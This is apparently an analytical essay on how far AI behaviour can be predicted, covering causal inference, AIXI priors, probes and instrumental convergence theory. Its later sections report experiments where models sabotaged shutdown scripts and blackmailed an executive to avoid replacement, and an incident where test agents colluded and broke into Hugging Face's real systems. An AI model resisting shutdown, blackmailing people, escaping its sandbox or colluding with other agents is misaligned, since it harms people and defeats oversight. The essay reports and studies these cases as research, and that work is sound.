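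Knowledge of causes makes the AI's choice easier to predict. If the observer and the AI both knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, past patients with a blood pressure of 1 would be a fair guide to the new ones. Treatment 1 would then score 1.0 and treatment 0 would score 0.5, so the observer could predict that the AI would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that even a weaker assumption, which allows for a measured third variable, narrows the ranges.

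A more capable AI might be easier to predict in one respect. It would be more likely to know what the second drug does, so an observer who also knew could work out its choice. The remaining difficulty would then be the observer's ignorance of medicine, which studying the AI's past behaviour would do little to reduce.

The theorem covers everything that could happen but gives no probabilities, so a forecaster with reason to think model A much more plausible than model B could still make a useful bet. It doesn't apply to systems with feedback loops, and it doesn't account for anything the AI says about its plans. It also assumes that the AI cares only about its score. If training had taught the AI never to take certain actions, an observer who knew this could rule them out without the theorem.

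### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Some facts about an AI's beliefs are even harder to infer than its next action. By one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if the result would have been the same had they belonged to another group. Suppose patients in one group recover 70% of the time. The AI might believe that none of these patients would have recovered had they belonged to the other group, or that all of them would have, so the difference in recovery rate could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.3. Such a range always includes zero and is always 1 wide, so Bellot and colleagues conclude that behaviour can never show that an AI intends to be unfair by this definition, or that it is close to being fair. Behaviour does narrow the range for another definition they consider, which is based on the direct effect of group membership with everything else held fixed.

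We can partly infer how much harm an AI believes a choice would cause. Here, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better with the alternative. In the medical example, 40% of patients normally recover with treatment 0 and 40% fail to recover with treatment 1. These two groups might be the same people or entirely different people, so given only those percentages, the AI could believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms anywhere from none to 40% of patients.

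### AIXI and its starting assumptions

An observer might try to break the tie between models A and B by assuming that an ideal learner would settle on the simpler one. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined such a learner, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each a starting weight, or prior, that is higher for shorter programs. It updates the weights as it learns and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a standard of an optimal agent.

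The length of a program depends on the programming language. For a system that only makes predictions, this hardly matters, because changing the language changes the total number of errors by no more than a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no such guarantee. An agent's actions affect what evidence it gets, so a bad starting assumption can stop the agent from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it.

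Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI can pull a left lever that gives a reward of 0.2 per step or a right lever that gives a reward of 1. Its prior gives ten times as much weight to a "hell" environment as to all its ordinary hypotheses together. Hell behaves just as the ordinary hypotheses predict while AIXI pulls the left lever, and gives no reward forever once AIXI does anything else.

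1. While AIXI pulls the left lever, hell and the ordinary hypotheses predict the same observations. The evidence never favours either, so the weight on hell stays at $10/11$.
2. If AIXI pulled the right lever, it would expect at most $\tfrac{1}{11} \times 1 \approx 0.09$ per step, even if the ordinary hypotheses promised the maximum reward.
3. It expects about 0.2 from the left lever, so it keeps pulling that one and never learns what the right one pays.

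The same construction works for any behaviour that a program can specify, as long as AIXI expects more than an arbitrarily small amount of reward from it. For instance, a dogmatic AIXI might predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half of them right. If AIXI has a fixed lifespan, every possible behaviour is the only optimal one under some prior. Shah made a similar point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but in AIXI's case the reward is fixed and the agent's beliefs vary.

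*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing power, from taking any action.

Leike and Hutter call their bad priors unnatural, and nobody would build a system with such a prior on purpose. But they also report that attempts to define a natural programming language for AIXI have failed. Requiring the language to be easy to translate into a standard one raises the same problem of how to choose the standard. Their result shows that knowing an agent is optimal lets you predict very little about its actions unless you also know what it believed at the start. It doesn't suggest that real systems will be dogmatic.

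The more an agent explores, the less its behaviour depends on its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that explores enough will eventually try the right lever. Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to guarantee success can mean taking actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The prior also eventually stops mattering in some environments where no mistake is permanent, if the agent looks far enough ahead.

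This matters for the medical AI too, because grounding requires correct beliefs about every action, including the ones it rarely takes. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may remain wrong about the others. Someone watching the dogmatic AIXI pull the left-hand lever couldn't tell that it is very wrong about the right-hand one.

### Recovering a world model from an agent

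Access to the AI's world model would break the tie between models A and B. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what. If the agent adapts perfectly, the model is exact.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. Such an agent must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and an observer can recover those probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

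The method is to offer the agent choices between goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door, and the agent will pull it 100 times. The agent's first move commits it to a bet that the door will open at most $k$ times or a bet that it will open more than $k$ times. If $k$ is 10, a competent agent will probably bet on more than 10, and if $k$ is 90, on at most 90. If it switches at about 70, an observer can infer that the lever opens the door about 70% of the time, without touching the lever or looking inside the agent.

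Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows for them. Let $n$ be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. Let $\delta$ be its failure rate, which means that it achieves every such goal at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. If $P$ is a true probability and $\hat{P}$ is the recovered one, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

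For an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that fails 10% of the time on goals of up to 101 steps. For goals of up to 10,001 steps, the limit falls to about 0.007. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true probability is one in a thousand, the 101-step agent's error could be almost five times the probability itself. So an agent can be very competent without having learned how likely a rare disaster is.

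The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. They also argue that the good regulator theorem, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on, is weaker than people think, because an agent that does the same thing in every situation would count as having a model under it.

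The method was tested on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the method had to recover only $20 \times 5 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ probabilities, and nobody could list all the states of a real setting such as a hospital.

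Later work addresses some of the other assumptions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) assumes that no general agent is equally good at everything, and separately checks what an agent has learned about each transition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

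These theorems don't contradict the medical example, because they let the observer choose the agent's goals, which is much more informative than watching it pursue one. Even so, recovering the probabilities for normal conditions wouldn't help with the second drug. The observer of the medical AI already knows how often each treatment leads to each combination of blood pressure and recovery, and still can't tell whether blood pressure causes recovery. Richens and colleagues point out that agents can pursue new goals without knowing such causal relationships, but need to know them to adapt to new environments.

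The 2024 theorem shows that an observer can recover causes from an AI agent's behaviour, but the observer has to watch the agent adapt to many changes. If those changes include a drug that holds blood pressure constant, the observer has already seen which treatment the agent picks in that case. The recovered model would be more useful for predicting how the agent will respond to changes that nobody has tried.

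An observer with a perfect copy of the AI's world model would still need to know the AI's goal, and have some idea of how well it plans, to predict its choice. The 2025 theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

### What a model's internals add

A developer can usually test an AI as well as read its past records. For a medical AI, they could describe a patient who is taking the second drug and see which treatment it picks. The limits in the medical example apply when nobody can run such a test, or when the AI might behave differently in a test than in a hospital.

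Developers can also examine a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. An agent's choices are calculated from its activations, so the activations hold at least as much information as the choices, and sometimes more. For example, an AI might know that a drug is dangerous but prescribe it anyway because of a planning error. Developers might find that knowledge in its activations, even though its behaviour would suggest ignorance.

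*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) tested whether a language model's activations can predict what it will do. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. At the end of each sentence, the researchers recorded activations from the middle of the network and used a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to predict how likely a given behaviour was to follow. In every setting tested, the probe did much better than random guessing or always predicting the average. It predicted very accurately whether the behaviour was more likely than not, but was less accurate about the exact probability.

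This is useful evidence that a model's internals can be used to predict what it will do. But the prediction comes after the model has started to reason about the task, which may be too late for someone deciding whether to deploy it. The probe also predicts whether a broad kind of behaviour will occur, not the model's exact words. *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) found a similar pattern in small simulated agents. Their early internal activity was a better predictor of whether they would eventually complete their task safely and efficiently than of individual events, such as the next hit from a threat.

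Probes also have the problem of new settings. A probe is trained on activations paired with the model's later behaviour, and Richens and colleagues note that it may need retraining if the model or its environment changes. Two probes could fit every past patient equally well and disagree about patients on the second drug, as models A and B do.

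## Predicting intermediate goals when the final goal is unknown

The observer of the medical AI knew its goal exactly and often still couldn't predict its choice. Instrumental convergence is the best-known attempt to make predictions without knowing the goal. If capable agents seek things like money or staying switched on whatever their final goals are, people could predict some kinds of action from general principles alone, with no record of the agent's past behavior.

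### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argues that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm unless its designers take care. He expects any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system to improve and protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. This prediction leaves open how hard the drives are to counteract.

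Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading. Filing a tax return helps people with almost everything else they want, because it keeps them out of trouble, but nobody has a drive to do it. His list of intermediate goals is similar to Omohundro's, and he gives exceptions to nearly every item.

An agent with a goal for the future usually has a reason to survive, but a program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy. Bostrom thinks preserving the goal matters more than survival for such programs. If an agent wants paperclips and someone changes it to want staples, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change. It might still change its own goals in some situations. For example, if others will only trade with an agent that values keeping promises for its own sake, it could gain by becoming such an agent and letting them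 verify that it has.

Intelligence and knowledge also help with most goals, but they take time and effort to acquire, and an agent with a reliable adviser may not need much of either. An agent with inconsistent probabilities could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it has little reason to correct them if it never expects to meet one. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

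Bostrom makes his boldest claims about resources. People often stop acquiring things when the effort is no longer worth it, but he expects better technology to reduce the effort. A superintelligence with no rivals could launch one self-copying space probe and eventually gain the resources of many galaxies. Even an agent that wanted only 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count repeatedly. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and checking had no downside. An agent with poor technology, or one whose rivals had already claimed everything within reach, might not seek more resources.

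Bostrom claims that this kind of prediction works better for more intelligent agents. That seems right when those agents have good reason to survive or acquire resources. But a more intelligent agent would also be better at recognising when it has no such reason, and at finding ways to reach its goal that need few resources. Bostrom also warns that an agent might pursue these intermediate goals in ways that people would never think of.

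### Turner's theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. The agent is optimal, meaning that it always takes the actions that earn the most reward. They studied what such an agent would do under most reward functions.

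Suppose that shutting down leads to one end state, while staying on lets the agent choose between three others. The agent remains in its end state forever and cares only about its average reward in the long run, so nothing that happens along the way matters. Now draw the values of the four end states independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each state is equally likely to have the highest value, so

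$$P(\text{staying on is best}) = \frac{3}{3+1} = 75\%$$

With 1,000 end states available to an agent that stays on, the figure is $1000/1001$, or about 99.9%.

This predicts a kind of action but not an outcome, because each of the three other end states is best for only 25% of goals, the same share as shutdown. Turner and colleagues similarly note that an optimal robot tends not to stay forever in the exact centre of a room, but only because there are so many other places to be.

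The 75% figure depends on how the goals are drawn. If half of all goals gave shutdown the highest value, staying on would be best for only half of them. The theorem doesn't require a distribution over goals, because it applies to any reward function and covers every way of rearranging its values among the states. If the four values are 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 arrangements, and shutdown gets the 10 in six of them. Staying on is best in the other 18, which is again 75%. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour staying on, they mean most of the rearrangements of each one, with every arrangement counted equally.

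Real goals are not a random sample of arrangements. A developer who wants an AI to shut down on request will try to give it one of the six goals that favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power. That is a plausible claim about engineering, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

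The theorem also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future. If the agent cared only about its next reward, and each choice led first to a single intermediate state, shutting down would be best as often as staying on. The other assumptions are that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and that the environment has enough symmetry to match one set of end states with part of another. Turner later argued that perfect optimisation isn't essential, because for most rearrangements of a goal, even an agent that picks at random among good-enough plans has an incentive to keep its options open.

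Turner and colleagues show that the theorem covers a version of the video game Pac-Man with its usual rules but any scoring system. Death leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others, so most scoring systems favour staying alive. But the real world continues after people switch an AI off. They might finish its task themselves, give up, or build another AI, so the model may need three end states for shutdown instead of one.

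If shutting down and staying on can each lead to three outcomes, the share of goals that favor staying on depends on whether the agent can choose among the outcomes of shutdown. Suppose that it can't, that those three outcomes are equally likely, and that the values of all six outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve. Shutdown is then worth the average of its three values, while staying on is worth the best of its three, because the agent can still choose. Staying on is better for about 81% of goals. If the agent could pick the outcome before shutting down, perhaps by leaving instructions, shutdown would also be worth the best of its three values, and the figure would fall to 50%. So a forecaster needs to know how much control the agent would give up by shutting down.

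Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many goals. If the value of each end state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down can expect 0.5, while one that can still choose between three end states can expect 0.75. Power in this sense isn't always worth seeking. They describe an environment where seeking it is a detour for most goals, but a few goals benefit so much that they raise the average.

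### Random goals and whole plans

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reaches a much less worrying conclusion from a similar starting point. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires give a value to every complete history of the world, including Sia's own choices. To be fair to Bostrom, Gallow assumes that people know nothing about these desires and treats them as random. He assumes that every history has the same expected value and is as likely to be better than expected as worse, and that the values of different histories are independent.

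Gallow proves that, given any two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, some options can be more likely than others to be its favourite. An option with many possible results is worth an average of their values, which is rarely extreme, so an option with one certain result is more often the best or the worst. With random desires, Sia is therefore slightly more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, their chances of being the favourite are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

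He also proves that if Sia has $n$ options, each has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of being chosen. With four options, the minimum is 12.5%. A forecaster who knew nothing about Sia's desires therefore could not rule out any action, even one that seemed pointless.

Gallow finds two other tendencies. One is to keep the same desires. Suppose Sia can choose between prizes A and B, but knows that if it changes its desires, it will take A. Sia can then keep its desires and take A, keep them and take B, or change them and take A. If each of these is equally likely to be the one Sia most prefers, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

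The other tendency is to choose actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. If it knows all the prizes in advance and each is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will turn down the first. This tendency is different from wanting to survive, and the two can conflict. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or a gamble with a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives the gamble, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with the gamble than with the safe option, so if Sia's desires are random, they will usually favour gambling.

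He finds no general tendency to seek resources, technology or greater intelligence. If anything, becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what it would then decide to do. He concludes that the tendencies he does find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

Critics reply that Gallow's models include no actions like those on Bostrom's list, which put an agent in a better position to act later. They also argue that the relevant question is which first step Sia is likely to take, not which of two complete plans Sia is likely to prefer. Suppose nine of ten plans begin with building better tools. Sia may be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, as Gallow proves, but if all ten are equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that Sia will begin by building tools.

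One critic proposed a test case in which the state of the world is a list of 1,000 numbers and the agent has a million steps to change them. Better technology would let the agent make bigger changes, so the critic expected most random goals to favour getting it early. Gallow answered that his results cover every possible decision, and that two tendencies would oppose each other in this one. More plans begin with getting the technology, which makes that choice more likely, but those plans may leave more to chance, which makes it less likely. He didn't know which effect would be larger.

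The critics seem right that a forecaster should ask how the best plan begins, and Gallow's own example of the ten prizes supports them. But their argument also shows that convergence depends on the environment. The forecaster has to know that tools make more good plans possible than they rule out, which is a fact about the environment rather than about intelligence.

Both sides also assume that goals are far more random than real ones are likely to be. An agent that likes a world with 1,000 paperclips will probably like one with 1,001 about as much. Gallow's assumption that values are independent rules this out. His percentages and the 75% in the shutdown example are therefore useful for finding out what follows from complete ignorance, but they aren't estimates for any real system.

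### More resources than what?

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, puts Bostrom's argument about resources into three steps:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Whatever a superintelligent agent's goals, acquiring extreme levels of resources almost always promotes them.
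3. So, whatever its goals, it almost always has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of resources.

Sharadin, also a philosopher, accepts the first step but argues against the second. On one common view, an action promotes a goal by making it more likely, which requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing is the obvious baseline, but it fails when a job applicant will get the job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing then promotes the goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other particular action.

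Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but that is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between those two options. Sharadin compares the argument to the claim that a man called Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals, because it would serve him better than cooking and eating poison. That doesn't give anyone a reason to avoid Brett, because he can eat other things.

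Sharadin rejects the dangerous claim that extreme resources are better than *moderate* ones for almost any goal. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. He adds that people could ensure that agents very rarely face a choice between extreme resources and none, for instance by guaranteeing every agent a basic income.

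Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests a reply. If a dollar gives the agent a 99.9% chance of getting its gum and a million dollars gives it 99.99%, an agent that cares about nothing else has a reason to get the million. But this holds only if getting the money has no downside for the agent. An agent that wants gum now would fail if it made a million dollars first. Sharadin also thinks that any reasons of this kind would probably be very weak, so even a small downside could outweigh them.

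His objection works against the claim that *almost any* goal makes an agent dangerous. It is less reassuring about goals with no natural limit, such as making as much money as possible. People might well give an AI such a goal, and a forecaster who expects this doesn't need the broader claim to predict danger.

### From useful to pursued

In his thesis, Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Some people respond that a superintelligence could acquire resources with much less sacrifice. Gallow replies that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this response assumes something about the agent's desires.

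A more capable agent can do the same work in less time, which helps with any goal that has a deadline. But greater capability doesn't make an agent mind less about breaking a rule it cares about. David Thorstad (2026) says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

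Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Most people want some money, but few rob banks, and hardly anyone seriously tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe requires the third claim, and Thorstad thinks that neither Turner's theorem nor the informal arguments establish it. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when agents that seek power tend to take it from others.

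The usual informal argument is that developers will probably give AI systems the wrong goals by accident. Thorstad accepts that some error is likely but says its size matters. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have a wrong goal but be harmless. To be catastrophic, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it would accept that loss.

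Defenders of the convergence thesis concede part of the objection. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that the thesis contains an important truth, but accepts that it doesn't help predict an agent's choice in the many situations where no option gives the agent more power than the others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people's ability to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, but concedes that knowing the direction of a pressure without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

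Thorstad also doubts that advanced AI would make crude mistakes about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer when asked, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do if it found a harmful shortcut while working on a task.

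### Shutdown and blackmail experiments

Researchers have tested language models in situations where disobedience or harm would help with a task. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the computer down. The models could edit the script.

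In early tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. In the full study, several models sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. The highest rate of interference in any condition was 97%.

Instrumental convergence offers an easy explanation for the interference, since an AI that has been switched off can't finish its maths problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a different one in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same test and found that it took solving the problems to be its main job. When they made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering. The models also complied when asked to shut themselves down partway through their work.

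This is good evidence that these models had no strong attachment to staying on. But it doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning, since a system that disables a shutdown script to finish its task is removing an obstacle to its goal, even if it has that goal because it misunderstood its instructions.

Another result from Palisade fits this account less well. Models resisted shutdown more often when the prompt said they would never run again. Whether a model will run again doesn't affect its ability to finish the current problems, so an agent that cared only about finishing them should have ignored that statement. The models may instead have been imitating the many stories in their training data about machines that fight to survive.

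In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested more harmful behaviour by giving 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, which weakens Thorstad's argument from moral understanding.

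The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so these rates don't show how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The scenario also resembles the plot of a thriller, with an affair that is obviously there to be exploited. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This is evidence against the idea that it was only playing along with a test, but a model can still imitate a story when it believes the situation is real.

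Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute criticised this kind of research more generally in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. A useful control would vary whether the harmful act could work. If models reason about means and ends, they should stop blackmailing an executive who cannot affect the decision to replace them, but the executive's power should matter less if they are imitating a familiar story.

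The models in these studies are now more than a year old, and later ones may behave differently. The experiments show that instrumental convergence can identify a kind of behaviour worth testing for. But it is little help in predicting how often that behaviour will occur, since one sentence in the instructions changed o3's rate of sabotage from 79% to 7%.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

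People who accepted instrumental convergence had reason to expect this kind of behavior. Information and access help with many goals, including doing well in a test, so a capable agent may try to get more of both than its developers intended. Other agents can be a resource too. A forecaster could have said this without knowing anything about these particular agents, and it would have been a good reason to check whether the test environment was sealed.

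The same forecaster could not have predicted the target or the date. Hugging Face had something the agents wanted, but so might many other organisations, and an agent that looks for useful information in one test may not do so in the next. Even the motive would have been hard to guess. METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and not to steal answer keys, although stealing the answers is the obvious prediction for an agent trying to get a high score.

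Both motives fit instrumental convergence, because knowing how the scorer works and knowing the answers would each help an agent score well. But the thesis could have explained almost any theft of useful information in the same way, so the incident supports it less than it first appears to. The thesis also doesn't explain why about 500 of the agents stayed out of the attack, though they were in the same test and presumably had much the same reasons to join.

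## Whether intelligence has general laws

Expected utility and instrumental convergence rule out little until a forecaster adds facts about a particular agent and its surroundings. This may be because the theory of intelligence is young and better laws are still to be found, or because intelligence has few general laws.

### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and its total stays the same in a collision. If a 2 kg trolley moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1 kg trolley and sticks to it, the pair moves off at 2 metres per second whatever the trolleys are made of, because $2 \times 3 = (2 + 1) \times 2$.

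Fitness is roughly an organism's ability to leave offspring. Biology makes little sense without it, but nobody can write a simple formula that calculates it from an organism's traits. Ngo thinks no simple formula exists, because a formula would have to describe the organism's whole body, its genes and its environment.

Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness, which is hard to put in a formula. People who hold this view find it natural that a simple theory could describe intelligence in general, or that contradictory preferences are bad even for an agent that is good at avoiding money pumps. Ngo was sceptical because the intelligence we can examine, in brains and neural networks, is messy. He granted that people can do many things evolution never prepared them for, which suggests something simple underneath.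 But animals can also thrive in new environments, and fitness is still hard to put in a formula.

The disagreement matters most when people extrapolate from humans to much smarter agents. We predict each other well enough by assuming that people have beliefs and goals. Ngo asked whether applying this approach to a much smarter agent is like using Newton's physics instead of Einstein's, which works except in extreme cases, or like cavemen using their intuitions about physics to reason about space. A friend told Ngo that if his brain were scaled up to be far larger, a contradiction in his moral preferences would break his thinking. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent could still be an odd assembly of parts, and that there may be no single correct way to scale a person up.

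Fitness does have some exact mathematics, though. Suppose that a share $p$ of a population of bacteria carries a certain gene, and that each carrier leaves $w$ descendants for every one that a non-carrier leaves. Ignoring chance and mutation, the share in the next generation is

$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + (1 - p)}$$

If $p$ is 10% and $w$ is 1.1, the share rises to about 10.9% in one generation and reaches half after about 23. The equation works for any such gene, but someone has to measure $w$, usually by counting descendants, and $w$ may change when the environment does. Expected utility has the same limitation, since someone has to learn the agent's probabilities and utilities.

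### Is there such a thing as perfect rationality?

Abram Demski, a researcher in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought Ngo had misdescribed his opponents. Demski himself thought rationality was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that a theory of it would be worth having whichever it resembled more. He argued by analogy that biologists who had noticed the similarities between animals, but had no theory of evolution, should have wanted to invent one.

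That is a good reason to do the research, but a theory of intelligence that resembled the theory of evolution might let forecasters predict only kinds of action, not the exact actions. Someone who understands evolution can predict that bacteria exposed to an antibiotic for long enough will probably evolve resistance, but usually can't predict which mutation will provide it.

Ngo found the criticism helpful and split his claim into two questions. The first is how lawlike the best description of intelligence will turn out to be. The second is whether "perfect rationality" is well defined, so that smarter and smarter agents approach some definite limit. Studying working systems can reveal laws, as when people worked out how voltage, resistance and current are related long before they knew about electrons. But it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be, such as whether it would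 live forever or have infinitely many children. One organism can be fitter than another without there being a fittest possible organism, and Ngo suspected that the same is true of intelligence. If so, theorists who study the limit may learn little about real systems.

Demski agreed in part. He pointed to logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It defines good reasoning by how a reasoner improves as it computes for longer, rather than starting from a reasoner that already knows everything. But it still needs enormous computing power, and Ngo doubted that researchers could get far by starting from an ideal that might not make sense and trying to make it practical.

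Even a well-defined limit may not help a forecaster. Perfect play in chess is well defined, but this didn't help anyone predict Deep Blue.

### Ngo asks for predictions

In 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Ngo argued that people often overestimate how well an elegant theory fits what they have already seen, and that predictions made in advance are almost the only reliable protection against this. He expected a deep theory to have many applications that nobody had thought of beforehand.

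Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions come true all the time, but people dismiss them as common sense. For example, it predicts that people will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's explanation of why people enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everybody already knew that they do. But without evolution, there would be no particular reason to expect creatures to want sex rather than to roll down hills.

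Yudkowsky is right that old evidence can support a theory. An observation supports a theory if it would have been less likely had the theory been false, no matter when people made the observation. But someone who already knows the answer is a poor judge of whether the theory implied it. Ngo pointed out that people have often misapplied evolutionary psychology in this way. This risk is greater for expected utility theory, because any behaviour maximises some utility function.

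Yudkowsky also asked what novel prediction had come from probability theory. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard, every algorithm that uses expected utility would count in that theory's favor, though he thought this would show little about what happens inside an advanced AI. He later explained that people ask how anyone knows that a particular piece of calculus describes the planets' motion, rather than expecting predictions about the planets to prove calculus itself.

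Ngo accepted this for calculus because its application to planets is clearly defined, but he wasn't convinced that expected utility has an equally clear meaning outside artificial problems. He compared it to calling changes in human culture "evolution", a suggestive metaphor for something real, but one that may fail in new circumstances, such as a world where AI systems shape the culture.

Yudkowsky's distinction seems correct, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence about AI. He predicted that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes by how much it values them and how likely they are, and divide its limited resources accordingly. But he acknowledged that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, and that he would speak with far more confidence about thermodynamics.

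### Wentworth's bacteria

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, then proposed a prediction that biologists could check. A bacterium can often turn a substance A into B and B back into A, because its surroundings are sometimes rich in one and sometimes in the other. If turning A into B uses a unit of ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, and turning B back into A recovers none, a bacterium that did both at once would waste energy. Wentworth therefore predicted that it would suppress one of the two reactions.

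Wentworth's general prediction is that, at any given time, one can assign a value to every such substance so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose inputs are worth more than its outputs. Call the values $v$, and count spent ATP as worthless. If both of the reactions above were running, the values would have to satisfy

$$v(A) + v(\text{ATP}) \le v(B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(B) \le v(A)$$

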